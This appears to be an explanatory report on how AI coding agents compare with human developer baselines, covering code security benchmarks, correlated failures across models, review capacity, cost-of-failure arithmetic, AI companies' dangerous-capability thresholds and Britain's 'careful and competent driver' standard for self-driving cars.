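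Two other benchmarks, SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, test agents on tasks from real software projects. Human developers had introduced vulnerabilities when they did the same work. On SusVibes, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. On SecureVibeBench, even the best agent produced few solutions that both worked and were secure.

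Kadam also tested 13 current models and found that more capable ones generally wrote more secure code. Agents using frontier models still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

That figure counts all the tasks, including those where the agent's code didn't work. Suppose an agent writes working code on 70 of 100 tasks, and 40 of those solutions are insecure. Only 30 solutions are both working and secure, and a user who checks only that the code runs would have a 57% chance of getting a vulnerable one.

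These tests have the same selection problem as the Copilot study. The original developers all introduced a vulnerability, so they would all score zero for security, and no agent could do worse. The agents' many failures also don't show that they write less secure code than people, because the tasks come from places where security is unusually hard to get right. Agents probably do better on ordinary work.

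The later human fix is not a fair baseline either, because a developer usually writes it after someone has reported the vulnerability and so knows what to look for. An agent given the same report would have a much easier job than one that had to notice the danger by itself.

Researchers could give the same tasks to a new group of developers who don't know about the vulnerabilities, then compare their success rate with the agents'. Some of the developers would probably avoid the original mistake. Both groups would need to get the same hints about security, or none.

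A random sample of ordinary tasks would avoid the selection problem, but it would have to be very large. If developers left a vulnerability in 5% of tasks and agents in 7%, researchers would need about 2,200 tasks from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to search both sets of code equally thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

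## If a model and a developer made errors equally often, would the risk be the same?

The risk would probably differ. An error rate doesn't measure how much code the model and the developer each write, how serious their errors are, how many programs share those errors or whether anyone notices them in time. The best evidence concerns shared errors, though human programmers share errors too. There is much less evidence that AI errors are more serious or harder to find.

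### More code at the same error rate

Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month with 10 defects per thousand lines, and its reviewers find 80% of the defects. The team then adopts a model that makes errors at the same rate but writes five times as much code.

| Lines written | Lines reviewed | Defects made | Defects shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 100 |
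| 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 420 |

Suppose developers write 10,000 lines of code containing 100 defects, and reviewers catch 80 of them, so the team ships 20. A model that makes errors equally often but writes 50,000 lines would produce 500 defects. If review grows as fast as the code, the team ships 100 defects, five times as many as before. If the reviewers can still read only 10,000 lines, it ships 420, or 21 times as many. To keep shipping only 20, the team would have to catch 96% of all the defects.

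The increase in real projects may be smaller and shorter. *The Hidden Cost of Vibe Coding*, a blog post by TestCollab, which sells testing software, describes a 2026 conference paper on projects that adopted AI tools. The number of lines added nearly quadrupled in the first month, but the rise averaged only 29% and faded after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and stayed up. A brief increase in new code can therefore leave lasting warnings if nobody fixes them. But the code also became 42% more complex, so volume may not explain all the extra warnings.

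Code review shows signs of falling behind. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) thinks a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms supports the view that teams produce code faster than developers can read it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers using AI release more software but also work longer hours and fix problems after release.

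More code can also do more for users. If five times as much code provides five times as many useful features, the number of defects per feature stays the same, and many companies would accept that. A hospital that can tolerate only one serious failure a year would care more about the total number of defects. If a model writes five times as much code for the same feature, the user gets more defects with no added benefit.

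### Are AI-related defects more serious?

In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (PACIS 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied a large Chinese carmaker that gave developers an assistant similar to Copilot. They compared changes among adopters with those among non-adopters over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Adoption brought no statistically significant fall in defect density, but the defects were more severe.

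| Way of using the assistant | Defect density | Severity of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Asking it questions in a chat | Higher | Higher |
| Accepting its code completions | Lower | Higher |

Average severity can rise without any increase in the number of serious defects. Suppose developers used to make 100 defects, 20 of them serious, and code completion prevents 20 of the minor ones. The 20 serious defects now make up 25% of the total instead of 20%. This could explain the result for code completion, but it can't explain the result for chat, where defect density also rose. Developers may have used chat mainly for difficult jobs, which would produce more and worse defects with or without AI.

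The risk depends on the kinds of error as well as their severity. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues sorted problems that developers blamed on AI into 87 types. They searched GitHub for changes with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and confirmed 230 cases. They also found 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT had made a coding mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

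About 39% of the problems were functional, meaning the code did the wrong thing. A quarter were errors that a compiler or similar tool would usually catch, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Another 12% made the code harder to read or change. The rest concerned user interfaces, configuration, performance, tests and documentation.

Some of these errors would be unusual for a person. In one project, Copilot correctly updated the version number of a security library but made up the checksum, a long code that confirms a download is genuine. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. In another case, a developer asked ChatGPT to extend a program, and it deleted functions it had written correctly a few messages earlier. Half of the interviewees had received code that lacked features they had asked for.

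The list can't show how AI errors differ from human ones overall, because Tufano and colleagues didn't build a matching list for human code. They say 50 of the 87 types are new, but they compared the types only with earlier lists of AI errors. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought many AI faults resembled human ones, and three compared them to the mistakes of junior developers. The types are also uncertain, because two researchers who independently labeled the same GitHub change chose exactly the same labels only 40% of the time.

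Recent outages have been blamed on both AI-assisted and human-written code. Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one cause of a series of serious outages. In November 2026, US aviation authorities grounded all departures for more than four hours, and Microsoft's email service failed for most of the same day. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, blames these and several other failures that week on software that people had written and reviewed in the traditional way. Microsoft said a faulty fix it released in July had caused its outage and that AI agents had played no part. Woodruff offers less evidence about the other failures, but people can clearly cause very serious ones.

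### Programs that fail together

A backup program is useful only if it works when the main one fails. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same case once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If the same fault causes all their failures, they fail together once in 100 cases, and the second program adds no protection.

Engineers have tried to use this idea to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. If three programs fail independently, each once in 100 cases, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000.

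In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

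Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as chance would predict, and eight failed together on two tests. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For instance, several students measured an angle to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but forgot that 180 degrees meant a line as well as zero.

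Working separately therefore didn't stop people from making the same mistakes. Programmers tend to go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one small program, and that N-version programming could still help, though less than the theory predicted.

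### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original instructions, using five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. The next table compares these programs with the students' programs. The chance figure for the students comes from Derek Jones's post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

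| Result on one million tests | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Actual joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but Jones warns against concluding that models write more reliable code than people. Later studies with human programmers found error rates much lower than the students', so the students may have been a weak baseline.

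The agents' joint failures were closer than the students' to the number expected by chance, but their faults weren't necessarily more varied, because the count includes each test once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. About 90% of the students' joint failures involved two to four programs. Among the agents, 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests, which is about as many pairs as a single group of 16 programs that all failed together would produce. In 87 of those pairs, the programs came from different agent tools.

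Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

In the data Ron supplied, 14 of the agents' programs had exactly 421 failures each, which suggested they might contain the same fault. Jones also ran some of the programs on new data, and Shape of Code reports results for two of the 14 on five new sets of a million tests. Their failure counts were identical on one set and differed by one or two on the others. Jones concludes that their mistakes are slightly different, but the difference would hardly matter to a company relying on one program to back up the other.

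Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 tests, so voting gave little protection when most of a group shared the fault.

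### Copies of one model and mixtures of models

Using several copies of the same model helps even less. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, most of them small or old, on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking the model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

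It's less clear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Programs can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so Nogueira and colleagues' coding result is more relevant here, but neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026.

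*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that such results depend on what researchers count as chance, because differences in difficulty can make even unrelated models fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest. Suppose half the tests are easy and nobody fails them, while two unrelated programs each fail 2% of the hard half. Each program fails 1% of all tests, so multiplying the two rates predicts one joint failure in 10,000 tests. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02, or two in 10,000.

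Programs written by two models may fail on the same input because the models learned from the same data, or just because the input is hard. A joint failure therefore isn't always evidence that the models approach problems in the same way. But the cause matters less to someone who depends on the software, because the backup fails either way.

Shared errors also change the risk across many companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of shipping a certain vulnerability. If the chances are independent, about ten will ship it. If all 1,000 use identical code from one model, there is a 99% chance that none ships it and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten in both cases, but only the second could let an attacker break into all 1,000 at once.

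Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a related result for decisions such as hiring. If everyone switches to the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each used before.

Human developers' errors have never been fully independent either, because developers use the same libraries and copy the same answers from the web. Once someone finds a shared error, others also know what to look for in their own code. Still, a thousand developers probably vary more than a thousand copies of one model, so a company with an important backup system would be unwise to have one model write both the main system and the backup.

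### Can reviewers find the errors?

In interviews by Tufano and colleagues, 19 of 20 people said AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code. Nine mentioned constantly having to check and debug AI solutions, which sometimes used up much of the time they had saved. But almost all human code that reaches a reviewer also compiles and looks reasonable, so the interviews don't show that AI bugs are harder to find than human ones. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers both kinds of code with known faults and count how many they found in each.

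Developers seem to catch some AI errors early. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong approach in conversations with ChatGPT but only seven in code that developers had saved to a project. People probably notice when a program does something completely different from what they asked for. A missing check for an unusual input is easier to overlook, and it appeared 25 times in the conversations and 13 times in the saved code.

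Large changes are harder to review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) treats any pull request with more than 500 changed lines as a warning sign, because reviewers may lose focus. In Kerner's survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. Without such standards, a reviewer may not know whether to check every line or just confirm that the program runs.

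### Learning from mistakes and answering for them

A developer who causes an outage will probably be more careful next time, and colleagues can ask why it happened. To encourage this kind of learning, the company in *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) gives engineers regular feedback on their own defects and compares their defect rates in the three months before and after the feedback begins.

A model usually doesn't learn from a mistake in one company's code unless its maker retrains it. The company can add the lesson to the model's standing instructions, but the model may not follow them. Tufano and colleagues traced 24 problems to models not following instructions and 28 to models losing track of long conversations. But when a model's maker corrects a mistake, every user can benefit, while a developer's lesson may stay within one team.

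People remain responsible for the code a model writes, because a model can't lose its job or answer to customers. Some developers accept this. One recorded a correction as "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". Responsibility is less clear in organisations that rely on agents to review their own code. If nobody has read a change, a manager can still assign blame, but there may be no one who can explain why the code was written that way.

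### Cheap tests and repeated AI reviews

The best argument that these risks are manageable is that checking is also getting faster. In 1984, Knight and Leveson needed several hundred hours of computer time to run a million tests on each program. Jones ran the same number on each of 56 agent-written programs in about eight and a half hours in total, or nine minutes per program. Dan Luu's account of Centaur, the processor designer, suggests that a team can gain a lot from testing on that scale.

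More tests would have found the agents' main shared fault. It affected about 419 inputs in a million, so a program with this fault had a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. About 7,200 random tests would have had a 95% chance of catching it.

But random tests need a source of correct answers. Ron and colleagues had a carefully checked reference program, which few companies have for software they are still writing. Companies could instead compare the outputs of several AI-written programs, but this would miss any fault that all the programs shared. Models can also write tests, and seven of the 20 interviewees said this saved them a lot of work. But four of those seven, and one other interviewee, complained that the tests were naive or missed important cases. A model that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in its tests, as developers sometimes do.

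Repeating an AI review also helps less when the reviews miss the same defects. If each review finds 60% of defects, three independent reviews would together miss 6.4% (0.4³), but three that all overlook the same defects would still miss 40%. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated how well less accurate models performed, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the judge.

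A second AI reviewer should therefore help more if it runs on a different company's model, and adding tests that a person has checked against the customer's requirements should help further. Even these measures may not be enough for safety-critical software. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), a discussion among safety engineers, Martyn suggests that different models may have similar weaknesses and wants more research before anyone relies on voting among them.

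## Which human baseline suits which decision?

The best baseline is usually whatever the decision-maker would get without the model. For example, an employer choosing a coding tool should compare the tool's code with the code its own developers produce with their usual tools and reviewers. A company that makes pacemaker software needs a stricter standard, because a program can be dangerous even if it is better than what the available developers would have written.

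| Decision | Most useful comparison | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a developer or buying a tool | Whoever would otherwise do the work | Relying on a result against other companies' developers |
| Forecasting employment | The full range of paid developers, including their cost | Assuming that a model at the median will replace half of them |
| Judging dangerous capability | What people could do without the model, and the scarce experts they would need | Using the average developer |
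| Releasing critical software | A fixed standard, and a careful team with review and tests | Treating "better than average" as safe |

### Whoever would otherwise do the work

Suppose a charity's donation form is broken, and the only person who could fix it is a volunteer who is busy until next month. A model might still be the charity's best choice even if most professionals could outperform it. Comparing the model with the median developer wouldn't help the charity decide, because no such developer is available to it.

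The people in the comparison should have the tools they would really use. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none, since real drivers increasingly have them. Similarly, a company that already pays for an AI assistant should compare a new coding agent with its developers using that assistant.

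The drawback is that the result may not apply elsewhere. One company may give a job to a maintainer who knows the code, and another to a contractor who needs many times as long. Both could test the same model on the same job and correctly reach opposite conclusions. A company that sells a model therefore can't publish one figure that applies to every buyer.

This baseline can also be too low. If a clinic's current contractor often exposes patients' records, a model that does so slightly less often is an improvement, but the clinic shouldn't use either. It could hire someone better or pay for a security review, so the comparison should also include the other options it could afford.

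Employers can run the comparison themselves by assigning recent jobs at random to the model or to their developers, then having the same reviewers judge the results without knowing who did the work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes tests of general mental abilities, recommends separate tests on a user's own workflows for decisions about deployment. But a small trial can detect only large differences. With 50 jobs in each group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points.

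Hiring a developer is a slightly different decision from assigning a job. A new developer may be slower than a model this month but may know the project well in a year, and can also review colleagues' work and talk to customers. The employer should compare how the whole team would perform with the new developer or with the model.

### How the cost of failure changes the answer

An employer also has to consider price and what happens when a change fails. A simple way to combine them is:

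total cost per change = price + failure rate × harm from a failure

In the following invented example, a model is very cheap but fails more often than the median developer.

| Who makes the change | Price | Failure rate | Total if a failure costs $100 | Total if a failure costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $5 | 4% | $9 | $4,005 |
| Bottom-quintile developer | $120 | 8% | $128 | $8,120 |
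| Median developer | $200 | 3% | $203 | $3,200 |
| Expert | $600 | 1% | $601 | $1,600 |

When a failure costs $100, the model is the cheapest choice and the expert is the most expensive. Failures add only $1 to $8 to the cost of each change, so the ranking depends on price. When a failure costs $100,000, failures add $1,000 to $8,000, and the expert becomes the cheapest. The model's price is $595 lower than the expert's in both cases, but its extra failures add $3 per change at $100 per failure and $3,000 at $100,000 per failure.

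The model and the expert cost the same when a failure does about $19,800 of harm ($595 / 0.03). The median developer is the cheapest choice only if the harm is between $19,500 and $20,000. Below that range the model is cheapest, and above it the expert is. In this example, knowing whether the model fails less often than the median developer would almost never help the employer choose.

Most companies make both low-risk and risky changes. Suppose 95% of a company's changes would do $100 of harm if they failed and 5% would do $100,000. Giving every change to the model costs an average of $209 per change, and giving every change to the expert costs $651. If the company gives the risky changes to the expert and the rest to the model, the average falls to $89. Even if the company mistakes one in five risky changes for low-risk ones, the average rises only to $113.

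Failure rates are hard to measure precisely enough for these calculations. If the model's 4% came from four failures in 100 changes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 9.8%. If each failure caused $100,000 of harm, the model's total could be anywhere from about $1,600, the same as the expert's, to $9,800, more than the bottom-quintile developer's.

An average also leaves out the risk of a disaster. If one bad failure could bankrupt a company, the company should pay more to avoid it than the formula gives. The same is true if thousands of companies could ship the same error at once because they use the same model.

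### The median developer and jobs

The median is easy to understand, and a few extremely good or bad developers hardly affect it. It is also informative about a large part of the profession. If a model did better than the median developer at most parts of the job, for less money, many employers would have reason to change how they staff projects.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use percentiles to define their "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The current version, from September 2025, has these levels of performance above "no AI":

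| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The percentiles are based only on adults who have the relevant skill, so the sample for writing in English would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach the standard on most mental tasks, but a model can also reach a high level on one narrow task. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading models were already Competent at simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks.

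For code, a model's level depends on who counts as skilled. A model that beats 86% of everyone who writes code but only 30% of paid developers would be Competent if "skilled" means anyone who writes code, but not if it means paid developers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has a bigger problem because it compares AI with a "well-educated adult". Most well-educated adults can't program, so a model could match them at coding and still be of no use to an employer.

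The main objection to using the median for employment forecasts is that a job includes many tasks and the demand for them can change, so a model at the same percentile could lead to either fewer or more jobs. Suppose 1,000 developers spend 40% of their time writing code and a model takes over all of it. If customers want the same amount of software as before, 600 developers can do the remaining work. But if cheaper software leads customers to order twice as much, the remaining work needs 1,200 developers.

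Morris and colleagues also place the largest effects on jobs above the median. They expect job displacement at the Expert level, as more industries reach the point where AI can substitute for human labour. They think OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits the Exceptional level best. These are judgments, not the results of an economic model, but they suggest that a system might have to be much better than the median worker before employers could do without most of their staff.

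A forecaster therefore needs to know how a model compares with developers at several percentiles, such as the 20th, 50th and 90th, on work that resembles their jobs. The forecaster also needs to know the model's cost, including the time people spend checking its code, and to estimate how much more software customers would buy at a lower price. A single comparison with the median developer provides very little of this information, even if researchers could find a fair sample of developers.

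### The weakest fifth

Companies already employ developers from the bottom quintile and use their code. If a model makes fewer mistakes than these developers at a lower price, some customers would get better software by switching to it, even if the model is worse than most professionals. An employer looking for the first jobs to automate might also start by comparing the model with these developers.

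However, beating the bottom quintile doesn't show that a model is good enough. In the cost example, the model is cheaper and more reliable than the bottom-quintile developer, so it is the better choice of the two however much harm a failure does. But if a failure does $100,000 of harm, the model costs $2,405 more per change than the expert, so an employer that chose it based only on the comparison with the bottom-quintile developer would be making an expensive mistake.

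Being less reliable than the bottom-quintile developer doesn't always rule a model out, either. If the model failed 10% of the time instead of 4%, it would be less reliable than that developer, but when a failure costs only $100, its total cost would be $15 per change, compared with $128 for the developer.

The weakest developers can also improve. In the Personal Software Process course, the weakest quarter of developers cut the defects found in testing by about four fifths, though part of that drop was probably chance. A company that is unhappy with its weakest developers can train them or have someone review their code, and it should consider those options before replacing them.

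The weakest fifth of developers is most useful as a baseline for warning a company about its own staff. If a model considered too unreliable to use makes fewer errors than some of the company's developers, the company should check those developers' work more carefully too.

### Experts and dangerous capability

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by building a biological weapon. The average developer is a poor baseline for these tests. A model could be worse than most professionals at breaking into computer networks and still be dangerous, because it might let thousands of people without that skill break in.

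Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework that took effect in July, uses a different group of people for each danger.

| Danger | Human standard |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model could replace the rare specialist, one of perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit |
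| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five |

The baseline for known weapons is the same person without the model, and for new weapons it is the expert the team could not proceed without. Anthropic suggests imagining that the team had only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. Otherwise, each model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if several releases together made a large difference.

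The standard for AI research is the most directly relevant to code. It covers the entire research staff, so a model that wrote better code than every engineer would still have to do the staff's other work, such as deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for these employees.

The policy's second test for automated research doesn't mention human jobs. A model also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If progress would normally multiply the effective scale of AI systems by nine in a year, doubling the speed would multiply it by nine twice in that year, or by 81. Models could cause this by making human researchers much faster, even if they couldn't fully replace any of them. But the cause would be hard to establish if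 the company had also hired more people and bought more computers.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a lower standard. One way to cross the threshold was to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Later that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the entry-level researcher with "large, top-tier teams of human researchers".

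It is reasonable to worry when a company raises a threshold as its models approach it. The old standard had a problem, because entry-level researchers vary and their jobs change as they use more AI. But models can meet the new one only much later, when there may be less time to prepare. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

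OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI says it won't release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. For AI that improves AI, the two signs of the Critical level are "a superhuman research-scientist agent" and a large reduction in the time it takes to produce a new generation of models.

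The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this level is too late, because an AI system reaches it only once it is already better at AI research than the best humans. It also criticizes OpenAI for judging its own models and not defining a "generational improvement". It proposes that companies stop when a model's 50% METR time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision.

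The objection about timing is a good one, because a comparison with the best experts may show that a danger has arrived but gives little warning of it. A company therefore also needs earlier thresholds based on less skilled people. The proposed replacement is easier to measure in principle, but it still depends on a human baseline. METR would need to know how long skilled newcomers take on tasks of more than 300 working hours, and its earlier task set was already unreliable above 16 hours.

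How attempts are counted should also depend on the decision. For an employer buying a tool, the best of 50 attempts makes the model look better than it is. But someone attacking a computer network may be able to try 50 times and need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 92%.

A company should need strong evidence before it decides that a model is safe. When OpenAI assessed a model's ability to attack computer systems in 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. This approach is sensible when wrongly calling a model safe would do far more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

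### Teams and fixed standards for critical software

A whole team designs, reviews and tests critical software before people use it, so a lone developer's first draft is a poor guide to users' safety. The next table uses the earlier cost example, with harm at $100,000, and adds a review that costs $100 and catches 80% of failures.

| Who makes the change | Total without review | Total with review |
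|---|---|---|
| Model | $4,005 | $905 |
| Bottom-quintile developer | $8,120 | $1,820 |
| Median developer | $3,200 | $900 |
| Expert | $1,600 | $900 |

With review, the model, the median developer and the expert cost almost the same. Comparing the model's unreviewed code with a team's reviewed code would therefore have mostly measured the value of the review. But the similarity in cost depends on reviewers catching the same share of everyone's failures. If they caught only 60% of the model's, its total would be $1,705, nearly twice the median developer's. A good reviewer also doesn't always make up for a weaker author. If a failure cost $1 million, the model's total with review would be $8,105 and the expert's $2,700.

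The argument against a team baseline is that teams vary enormously and it is hard to tell who deserves the credit. Dan Luu estimates that a typical software company ships about a thousand times as many bugs per person as the processor designer Centaur. A study that compares a model with "a professional team" needs to describe the team's reviewers, tests and deadlines. It should also give the model the same support, because few companies would release unchecked critical code.

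A fixed standard avoids comparison with humans. A hospital might require that a program never gives more than the maximum dose of a drug and that it passes a specified set of tests. An overdose harms a patient just as much if a human programmer would have made the same mistake. A fixed standard also doesn't change when developers get better tools, and nobody has to find a representative sample of them.

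But someone has to choose the standard, and past human performance is often the best guide to what is possible. If the standard is too strict, a company might have to reject a new program and keep an older, more dangerous one. Very low failure rates are also hard to prove. If a program passes about 30,000 random tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the program would have to pass about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

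### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain faced a similar choice over self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with them than without them.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for self-driving cars. A car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, explains that careful and competent is a higher standard than average because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired, as well as skilled drivers who aren't always careful.

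The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, as evidence that the cars do better than average human drivers. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It doesn't show how the cars compare with careful drivers, since a large share of serious crashes may involve people who were drunk or on their phones.

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this. Serious crashes are rare, so the small British trials would not produce enough data, and crash rates vary between types of road. The figures would also be available only after the cars were in use. The draft principles therefore describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic laws, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, act predictably and stay within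 the limits of its design.

A similar standard for code would describe a developer who reads the requirements, asks when they are unclear, tests unusual inputs, follows the project's security rules and doesn't change systems without permission. Testers could check whether a model does these things on realistic jobs. This standard doesn't correspond to a percentile of developers, because an ordinary developer with enough time and good habits can meet it when a brilliant one rushing to meet a deadline might not.

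Under another rule in the draft, human data used as a comparison to prove a car's safety should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow the traffic rules. For code, that would mean developers who work on similar systems and had time to follow their own procedures. Few available studies have a baseline like this. The merged code in METR's study of maintainers comes fairly close, because it had been through the projects' normal reviews.

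The Act's second aim is also useful for software. A model that is as safe as a careful developer on each change can still cause more failures overall if it makes many more changes, so a company should check the total number of failures as well as the rate per change. The draft adds that vehicles shouldn't disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Similarly, a software change that reduces the average number of failures could still make a program worse for people who use a screen reader.

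Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that asking for one could delay the safety benefits. The respondents' objection is stronger for code, because a computer can run a million tests on a small program in minutes. It would make little sense to excuse a model from running them because a careful human wouldn't have had time.

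Good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good results afterwards, so the government must also monitor the vehicles and report on them every year. The vehicles' safety also depends on the people who repair and recalibrate them. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry criticised the draft for leaving out these people's skills. The safety of code likewise depends on the people who install and update it.

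Nobody yet knows how well the British standard will work. The principles were still a draft in late November 2026, when members of parliament debated the rules for driverless vehicles. A draft United Nations regulation has almost the same wording, and the department expects it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

### What a sound claim should state

A reader can choose the right baseline only if studies describe the ones they used, but many leave out important details, as *HumanVQA* found for image tests. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for details about the people, their test conditions and how their test differed from the model's. If a study reports different statistics for humans and AI, such as the best person's score and the model's average score across runs, it should explain why.

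The following list adds the facts that matter especially for code, with an invented study as an example.

| Fact to state | Example |
|---|---|
| People | 60 paid web developers from 20 companies, with a median of six years' experience |
| Recruitment | Random selection from each company's staff list; 40% of those invited took part |
| Human figure | The median developer, with results for the weakest fifth and best tenth |
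| AI system | The model's exact version, settings, tools and test date |
| Tasks | 30 recent bug reports, chosen at random from five projects |
| Knowledge of the code | None of the developers had worked on the projects |
| Conditions | Four hours per task for both sides; developers could use search engines but not AI |
| Attempts | One per task for both sides |
| Stage | Code as handed over for review, after the author's own tests |
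| Measure | Hidden tests, plus two reviewers who didn't know who wrote the code |
| Result | Success rates for both sides, with margins of error |
| Cost | Price per task, including the time people spent checking |
| Harm | What each kind of failure would cost a user |
| Funding | Who paid for the study and whether they sell the model |

A reader could tell from these facts that the invented study is relevant to a company that hires web contractors, but provides little evidence about maintainers or developers who use AI. Without these facts, the same result might appear in an advertisement as "better than professional developers".

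Some studies have no human baseline because they can't recruit suitable people or don't need them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers in these cases to explain why and to give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. Veracode's security results, for example, can show whether newer models produce safe code more often than older ones, but they shouldn't be presented as a comparison with human developers.
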